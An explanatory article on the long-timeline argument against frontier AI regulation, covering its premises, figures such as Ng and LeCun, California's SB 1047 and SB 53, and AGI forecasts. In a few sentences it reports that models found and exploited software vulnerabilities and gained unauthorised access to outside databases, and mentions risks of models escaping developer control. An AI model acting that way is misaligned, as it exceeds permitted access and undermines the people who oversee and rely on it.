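# Long AI timelines as an argument against frontier AI regulation

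## What is the long-timeline argument against regulating frontier AI?

Proponents of the long-timeline argument say that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is still far off, so governments should not yet put special legal duties on the companies that build the most capable models. They also say that rules written now would cost too much or address the wrong problems, and that legislators will have time to write better ones when the danger is clearer.

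Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described an earlier form of this disagreement in *'Long' Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025). Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and that safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies could take years or decades to put in place. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years or so, and wanted to focus on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions instead. Toner thinks this was a perfectly sensible thing to disagree about.

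### Rules on developers and rules on uses

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Most other AI rules apply to particular uses, such as what a police force or a power grid operator may do with an AI system. Frontier rules apply to developers before anyone has decided what a model is for. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) compares this with aviation, where the US regulator approves a new aeroplane before it flies and separate rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land.

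Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons for regulating frontier models themselves and not only their uses: a general-purpose model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither intended nor detected, users find ways round safeguards, and models spread. In February 2023, for example, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not stop a criminal who had a copy of a model.

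CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, found four duties in all of them: write a safety plan, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess each model for dangerous capabilities, and reduce any risks found. Many also require developers to report serious incidents. The American state bills typically set a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

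Liability, which makes developers pay for harm, is more contentious. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) observed that state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency after California's governor vetoed the bill SB 1047 in September 2024. The heaviest duty is licensing, which requires developers to get the government's permission to release a model or even to train one. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested that large-scale harm was possible and weaker tools seemed inadequate.

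Some frontier AI regulation is already law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Tam's *United States* (2026), a law-firm summary. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Federal safeguards were still voluntary in November 2026, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found members of both parties backing compulsory rules. The case for waiting has therefore changed since 2023. In the United States, it is now a case for holding off on a federal law, or on any rules stricter than transparency requirements.

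How strong the long-timeline argument needs to be depends on what a regulation requires. A licensing requirement can stop a product, while a requirement to publish a safety plan mostly takes staff time. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up with. Someone can accept nearly all of the long-timeline argument and still support mandated transparency.

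### AGI, and what a timeline is

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary considerably. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measure it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people, scored from 0 to 100%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind requires a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to both definitions, arguing among other things that human cognition is not general.

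The choice of definition matters for anyone who says that AGI is far away, because two people can agree on everything AI systems can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI is here. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult standard to systems tested in 2025. They fail because, despite their strong knowledge, they are weak on basics such as storing long-term memories. Yet a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that frontier AI already counts as AGI.

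A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. People usually quote one year from it, most often the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. This leaves out most of the forecast. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines. Kokotajlo is forecasting when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050.

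Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. He also gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years. He can therefore consistently say that transformative AI is probably more than a decade away and that it could well arrive before the end of the next presidential term. Campaigners on either side can quote the part of his forecast that supports their position.

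Medians from different people are also hard to compare because they can refer to different milestones. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and a standard example of a long-timeline forecaster, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anderljung and Korinek cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers with a median of 2047, but that is for unaided machines that outperform humans at all tasks, which is a much higher bar.

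### The argument in premises

Written out, the long-timeline argument has four premises.

1. Powerful AI is distant.
2. The catastrophic risks (mass casualties, very large economic damage, loss of human control over AI) arrive only with powerful AI.
3. Rules made now would be costly or badly aimed.
4. There will be time to act later.

Therefore, governments should wait.

Premise 1 puts the catastrophe far away only when combined with premise 2, because a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon while remaining useless at most office work. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by dangerous capabilities of this kind, and their definition does not mention AGI. According to CSIS, the American state bills cover models based on computing power and the developer's spending or revenue, and the risks they address include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious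 crimes that a model commits with little human control. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Someone who rejects that bill because AGI is decades off has to show that those dangers are decades off too.

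The argument needs premise 3 because long timelines would be no reason to oppose early rules that cost nothing and did no harm. Supporters of regulation concede part of this premise. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature action "could risk ossification" and that heavy rules could slow AI safety research.

Aim is the other half of the problem. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, recalls that the drafters of the EU's AI Act kept targeting the technical paradigm of the day, only to see it move on. Computing thresholds show how this happens. By CSIS's count, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos, whose reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House that spring, was not among them. (That may only mean that Epoch AI had no firm estimate for it.)

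Premise 4 does not follow from premise 1, because a distant danger leaves time to act only if people notice it early enough. For waiting to work, the time between the first convincing warning and the harm must be longer than the lead time, which runs from the decision to regulate until a rule is in force and works. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, defended premise 4 in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), written against SB 1047. He argued that to fear waiting, one must believe all of the following: that models will leap from harmless to catastrophic, that nobody will control them, and that policymakers will stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happens. He found the leap believable but the combination very unlikely, citing how fast the federal government moved in the pandemic.

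Ball's last condition is stricter than it needs to be, because worried legislators can still be slow. California took about 16 months after the veto of SB 1047 to bring a lighter law into force, which is near the top of his range. But California wasn't responding to an emergency, and his claim is about how governments behave in one.

### Three forms of the argument

People who make this argument rarely state all four premises. They say that regulation is premature, that the risk is speculative, or that the subject is a distraction, and these complaints rest on different premises.

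| Form | The complaint | Premises it needs | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature | It is too early to know what to regulate | 3 (badly aimed) and 4 | Nothing |
| Speculative | There is no evidence of the risk | 3 (costly) and 4 | A rule needs evidence of the danger first |
| Distraction | Present harms matter more | 1, 2 and 4 | Work on one problem takes attention from the other |

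The argument that regulation is premature does not depend on a timeline forecast. Leicht does not know which technical paradigm AI will end up in, and so does not know whether the law should govern models, systems or companies. That concern would apply equally if AGI were two years away. A long timeline supports the argument only indirectly, by making it more plausible that there will be time to find out.

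The speculative form of the argument depends on the available evidence, which changes over time. In 2024 Ball wrote that currently available models were not dangerous and that most supporters of SB 1047 basically agreed. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, described once-hypothetical risks as documented. It reported that models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Baker Botts noted the same month that the incidents AI companies had disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Whether the risk still counts as speculative depends on whether the standard is evidence of the capability or of a catastrophe. Under either standard, this form of the argument needs premise 4, because the evidence has to arrive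 before the harm does.

The distraction form of the argument depends most heavily on when advanced AI will arrive. Toner recalls the position that governments should deal with bias and surveillance because advanced AI is nowhere in sight. That position loses much of its force if advanced AI is near. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* offers a version based on uncertainty, pairing the complaint about distraction with advice to dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Someone can accept this version without believing that AGI is distant, as long as they believe no one can say when it is coming.

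### Distant, uncertain and unlikely

People often substitute one claim for another when they describe AGI as distant, uncertain or unlikely. A forecaster who is almost sure that AGI will arrive in the 2050s thinks it is distant, but neither uncertain nor unlikely. Ord's forecast is mainly uncertain, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of ever arriving thinks it is unlikely, and may have no view about the date.

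The policy advice differs in each case. If AGI is distant, a legislator can subtract the lead time from the expected date and start work on regulation then. If it is unlikely, she has to weigh a small chance of a very large loss against the cost of the rule. If the date is uncertain, she isn't justified in planning for the late end of the range. Forethought's essay compares this mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts find that outcome credible too.

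The word "speculative" can cover all of these claims, and "unlikely" is also ambiguous, since it can describe either the arrival of powerful AI or a catastrophe after it arrives. A person may think AGI is five years away and almost certainly harmless. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by critics at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, responds separately to the thesis that policymakers can set aside "speculative" risks and the thesis that they need not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate.

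### The opposite route

Proponents of the race argument reach the same conclusion but deny premise 1. They say powerful AI is near and domestic rules would let a rival, usually China, get there first. This argument has been the more influential of the two in the United States. CSIS describes the Trump administration as focused on winning the AI race, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

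If people treat both distant AI and imminent AI as reasons not to regulate, the forecast may matter little to their conclusion. A forecast is decisive for someone when reversing it would change what they conclude. Ball's 2024 essay suggests that the forecast was at least partly decisive for him, since he ends by granting that a short timeline to AGI "may well need a novel policy regime". Anderljung and Korinek, on the other side of the debate, grant that if progress slows, policy could become more reactive and respond after harms appear. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US and wants an indefinite pause on frontier development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong enough policy. Her point applies equally to people whose policy is to do nothing.

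## Who has used the argument, and against which laws?

Scientists and investors have made the long-timeline argument most clearly, against the calls for regulation that followed ChatGPT and against the European Union's AI Act. The argument played a much smaller part in the biggest American fight over frontier AI regulation, over California's SB 1047 in 2024. Most opponents of that bill gave reasons that would apply equally if powerful AI were two years away.

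### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In early 2015 a journalist asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng answered that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The problem might arise "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", and he did not know how anyone could work on it productively.

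His evidence was machine translation. Computers had processed more paired English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His argument depends on the limits of 2015 systems, so anyone who repeats it has to check whether newer systems share them.

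Ng made the argument briefly at a San Francisco conference in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In the same talk, reported in Fortune by Higginbotham (2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*), he said he did not object to committees studying the question, though he didn't want to sit on one. He was more worried about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing within a couple of years, and he suggested that the government might pay displaced workers to study.

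That is the distraction form of the argument, and it depends on the problem being far off. On both occasions, though, rather than opposing a law, Ng was explaining his own research priorities. The comparison works best for that purpose, because a researcher has a good reason to do something else if early work on a problem is useless. A legislator who wants to block an early rule also has to show that the rule would do harm.

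### Yann LeCun in 2023

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the argument to regulation. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he told the Financial Times that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive". LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who by 2023 were both calling for a slowdown in frontier development.

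Yann LeCun said in an interview that current models could not plan or really reason, and that human-level intelligence would take several conceptual breakthroughs. He compared regulating frontier models at that stage to regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before jet airliners existed. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. He also thought that early rules would entrench the big technology companies.

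LeCun's airline comparison helps him less than it seems. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, a year after the date he picked, and federal officials were licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft long before passenger jets existed. LeCun could reply that those rules dealt with the aeroplanes of the day, but most frontier AI rules likewise require developers to test the models they have already built and report what goes wrong.

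LeCun made his case for having time to act later in an interview with TIME. He objected to the idea that someone will turn on a superintelligent system and it will immediately take over. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, he said, and nobody would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested jet (TIME's *Yann LeCun*). This claim about how AI will develop could be true or false on any timeline.

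The forecast was probably not decisive for LeCun. He told the Financial Times that machines would one day be smarter than people in most domains, but would do our bidding and remain under our control. Someone who believes that would presumably oppose rules against loss of control even if he expected those machines next year. He also had a commercial reason, since Meta was promoting models that were more open than its rivals' and rules on development could make them harder to release.

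### Investors and founders

Two essays from the same autumn link the claim that AGI is distant to particular laws. Tim Davis is co-founder and president of Modular, which makes software for running AI systems. In *AI Regulation*, Davis (2023) wrote that AGI was "nowhere near close" and asked what governments were then trying to regulate. He gave no date for AGI. He noted that self-driving cars and the replacement of radiologists had not arrived as predicted, and he quoted Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The second half of Amara's remark is a reason to prepare early.

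In December 2023, Ashu Garg, an investor at the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, wrote in the firm's *Decoding AGI* that AGI was "several decades away" and concluded that there was no immediate need to regulate AI. Later in the same essay he put it "more than a decade" away. His guest expert, Naveen Rao, who co-founded the AI company MosaicML, was less sure. He put the chance of AGI at virtually zero within three years, 30% or 50% within ten years, and about 90% within thirty. Rao also opposed early rules, but his reason was that nobody can make laws for a problem they don't yet understand, and he compared trying to do so to writing traffic laws in 1850.

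Davis and Garg both had the EU's AI Act in mind, but the parts they mentioned have little to do with how far away AGI is. Davis complained about its ban on subliminal manipulation and its treatment of the recommender systems behind online shopping and social media. Garg mentioned disclosure requirements for foundation models and limits on police use of AI. These provisions may be bad, but they apply to systems that already existed, so a legislator who believed AGI was a century away could still vote for them.

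Davis also wanted some regulation of AI. He proposed amending existing laws on privacy, discrimination and copyright, along with watermarks for AI-generated content and voluntary transparency about research. In effect, he would regulate uses of AI now but not its developers, and he wanted to shield open-source developers from liability even when they knew their model was defective.

### What SB 1047 required

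State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It also covered versions adapted from such models at a cost above $10 million. The bill addressed "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

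Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, sets out the main duties. A developer had to:

- take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm
- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and give it to the state's attorney general
- be able to shut down completely any model it controlled
- assess each model for critical harms before using or releasing it
- hire an outside auditor every year

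The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This was less strict than a licensing requirement, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and needed nobody's permission, but much stricter than a duty to publish a plan.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. Early drafts created a new state division to oversee frontier models, but the final version gave enforcement to the attorney general and set up a nine-member board. Legislators also removed criminal penalties for perjury in safety certifications, replaced "reasonable assurance" against harm with "reasonable care", and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic had suggested amendments and shifted to measured support after Wiener accepted some of them. The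 Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Supporters of the bill said the dangers could come soon. Anthropic warned that serious misuse could come "in as little as 1-3 years". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described severe risks from "the next generation of AI" and called the bill the bare minimum. Among prominent opponents, LeCun came closest to replying that those dangers were decades away.

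### What the bill's opponents said

On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, citing the risks of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and easier access to biological weapons. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed their letter, and the next day Yann LeCun replied on X that many supporters of the bill had a "distorted view" of AI's near-term capabilities. He blamed inexperience, "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and wild overestimates of their employers' lead, VentureBeat reported.

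This argument does rely on AGI being far away, but it would also have needed premise 2, because neither of the employees' two risks requires AGI. The cyberattack incidents that the Carnegie Endowment later documented support the employees' view over LeCun's, though AI companies have disclosed none on the scale of the bill's critical harms.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the most careful of the objections in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers would have to follow government guidance that did not exist yet, and that no standard tests could tell them with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She called these "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but plenty of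 evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

Lofgren used all three forms of the argument in three pages without discussing when powerful AI would arrive. Her point about missing tests concerns the state of safety science, and it would still be true, and more alarming, if dangerous models were close. Wiener answered her complaint about neglected harms by saying that other bills dealt with them, and Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before he decided on SB 1047. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, then asked Newsom to veto the bill. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* quotes a passage in which they cited unnecessary risks to the state's economy and "very little public safety benefit".

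A larger group of opponents said that the bill regulated the wrong thing. Ng, the founder of an AI education company, wrote in TIME that it was a mistake to regulate a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. Google, Meta and OpenAI also objected to regulating development rather than harmful use, as did NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a letter from an industry coalition. OpenAI added that the federal government should handle national security risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly building an AI startup, feared that the bill would harm open-source software. She argued that nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to shut down, and that academic researchers would suffer most.

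Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made nearly the opposite of the long-timeline argument against California's SB 1047. Its chief legal officer warned that Chinese companies were catching up quickly, which made this "the worst time" for new burdens (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He also relied on fast progress to argue that the bill would reach startups. Three existing models had passed the bill's threshold of 3×10^25 operations for adapted models, up from none 16 months earlier, and he expected the number to triple within a year. He also objected to the perjury penalties, the new state division and the phrase "reasonable assurance", all of which legislators removed before the final vote.

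*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) paraphrases Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in June 2024 that the regulation in SB 1047 came too early and that the industry should first agree on responsible scaling policies, the companies' own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Two months later his company gave its estimate of one to three years. Someone can evidently think that a law is premature and that the danger is close, and the table shows that the opponents' case rarely depended on the danger being far off.

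| Opponent | Form | Did the objection rely on distance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | Premature | Yes |
| Lofgren | Premature, speculative and distraction | No, on missing tests and evidence |
| Chamber of Progress | Speculative | Not openly |
| Amodei (June 2024) | Premature | No, his company expected serious misuse soon |
| Ng | None of the three | No, on regulating applications instead |
| Google and Meta | None of the three | No, on regulating harmful use instead |
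| OpenAI | None of the three | No, mainly on federal responsibility |
| Li | None of the three | No, on harm to open-source and academic work |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Mostly the race argument | No, it leaned on rapid progress |

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, is the hardest to classify. In its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, policy director Todd O'Boyle accused legislators of "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies of what AI could look like". That could mean that such AI is far off or that it will never exist. Dean Ball argued more explicitly for waiting in his essay on timing, also from the SB 1047 debate.

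### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The only phrase in his veto message that could be cited in support of the long-timeline argument is his description of AI as "a technology still in its infancy". He used it to argue that rules must be adaptable, and in the same message he described AI's capabilities as growing at an impressive pace.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mostly concerns the bill's scope. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might prove equally dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The first objection is that the bill covered too little and the second that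 it covered too much, so they are consistent only if he wanted a different kind of law, one based on how people use AI.

He also objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This could be a request for a forecast, but he didn't offer one or suggest what it would show.

He agreed with Wiener about waiting, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He therefore rejected the strict version of the speculative form of the argument, under which regulation should wait for proof of harm.

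Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's stated objections. Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight draws on anonymous supporters, argued that nobody had opposed the bill for leaving out small models. It suspected that Newsom was repaying wealthy technology donors, but offered no direct evidence. The law he signed a year later is better evidence of which of his objections mattered.

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other researchers for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The group published its findings in June 2025, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the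 Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This definition is similar to SB 1047's definition of critical harms. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's computing threshold, and it applies to developers regardless of what their customers do with the model.

Newsom's complaints about scope apply almost as well to SB 53, which he signed, as to the bill he vetoed. The important difference is that SB 53 is a lighter, transparency law, with no shutdown requirement, no annual audit and no ban on releasing a model that its developer should have judged too risky. His request for analysis had also been met by then, at least formally. Both changes bear on premise 3, the claim that early rules are costly or badly aimed. Neither depends on powerful AI being distant, and Newsom signed SB 53 in a year when AI was advancing quickly.

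### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Several opponents of SB 1047 had said that Congress should act instead of California. Lofgren repeated this when she praised the veto, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz's lawyer argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by interfering with commerce between states. Even Wiener told reporters that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own.

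In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pre-empt state AI laws without passing a federal law to replace them. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove a modified version of this moratorium from the bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

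Supporters of pre-emption mostly argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules, and that China would benefit if they tried. Trump's order describes the United States as in a race with its adversaries. These arguments concern who should regulate AI and how delay would hurt the United States in a race, and none of them depends on AGI being far away.

The ten-year ban was nonetheless riskier if powerful AI was near. It would have kept states from acting until 2035 whether or not Congress passed anything, and federal safeguards were still voluntary more than a year after the Senate's vote. Rao's 2023 odds, which Garg had published in an essay against regulation, implied a 30% to 50% chance that AGI would arrive while the ban was in force. Members of Congress who thought powerful AI was near could support the ban only by trusting Congress to legislate quickly, while those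 who thought it was decades away could support it more easily. Even so, state laws on fraud, discrimination and deepfakes deal with AI that people already use.

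## Is powerful AI still far off, and do the risks wait for it?

In 2026, forecasters with much the same evidence gave median dates for powerful AI ranging from 2028 to 2050, and the median answer to one survey question was 2098. A long timeline is therefore easy to find and quote. Much of the difference arises because each group was predicting a different event.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent forecasting record). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is a much larger survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. It came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem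 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have answered Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which has been open since 2020. Kokotajlo's group predicts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
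| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
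| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and several other tests | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code | Mid-2028 |

People often quote the panel's 2050 date without its condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and the dates apply only if that happens: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast and multiply by 80%, the chances become 20%, 40% and 60%, and the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. This later date helps opponents of regulation, but the forecast still leaves a sizeable chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s.

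The panel's threshold was also very high, since a system that matched the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but failed at one desk job would not count. The Automated Coder involves only one occupation, so it makes sense that its forecasters expect it two decades earlier. Metaculus falls in between. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, requires a single unified system to meet all of them.

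Forecasts of powerful AI can depend on wording even when the definition barely changes. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the researchers in the AI Impacts survey forecast 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Slow adoption shouldn't explain it, since an earlier round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), instructed respondents to consider feasibility instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, estimates that framing alone can move a forecast by 10 to 15 years. Neither 2042 nor 2098 is strong evidence in an argument about law.

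Some disagreement remains even when people use the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One crux is whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on the chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of progress would happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. The company staff may know more, or they may have a greater stake in the answer.

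The record of these groups gives little reason to rely closely on any of them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that all had shortened their estimates and none was especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon. The estimates haven't moved steadily, either. The Metaculus median was June 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, but by July it had moved a month later. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, while the next update from his group, the AI Futures Project, reported timelines that were only "slightly shorter".

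The expert panel seems likely to have underestimated how quickly AI models will manage longer software tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. At the end of April 2026 the record at 80% success was about 1.5 hours, and the panel's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of that forecast with more than seven months to go. The same experts expected eight-hour tasks in 2030. In May the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, estimated that this measure was doubling about every four months, a pace that would reach eight hours by about the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, says in *What Experts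 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These results suggest that the panel's near-term forecasts lean late, but they don't show that 2050 is wrong, since a software benchmark tests far less than the full range of desk jobs.

### Kannegieter's case against "AGI by 2027"

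In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length essay claiming that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and would decide which country dominated the world. Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security*, on the legal site Lawfare, that this argument rested on several "leaps of faith". He named specific obstacles, often with numbers, so his essay is easier to check than many other arguments for a longer timeline.

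His clearest test was ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In July 2024 the best model scored 43%, against a human average of 84%. OpenAI's o3 passed 84% that December in a very expensive configuration, and in 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 52 cents a puzzle. The foundation then built a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which people solve every environment. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI had designed.

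Kannegieter claimed more broadly that language models can't reason, only match patterns. GPT-4 never got above 10% on arithmetic with five-digit numbers, for example, and models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer that B is A. This claim is now hard to defend in mathematics. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. The claim is easier to defend in open-ended research. In a July 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who posed the questions rejected both resulting papers.

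It is still unclear whether a shortage of training data will slow AI progress. Kannegieter cited a median estimate that high-quality public text would run out in 2028, which nobody can confirm or refute before then. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they need less new text. This works much better for code and mathematics than for the skills he worried about, which experts never write down.

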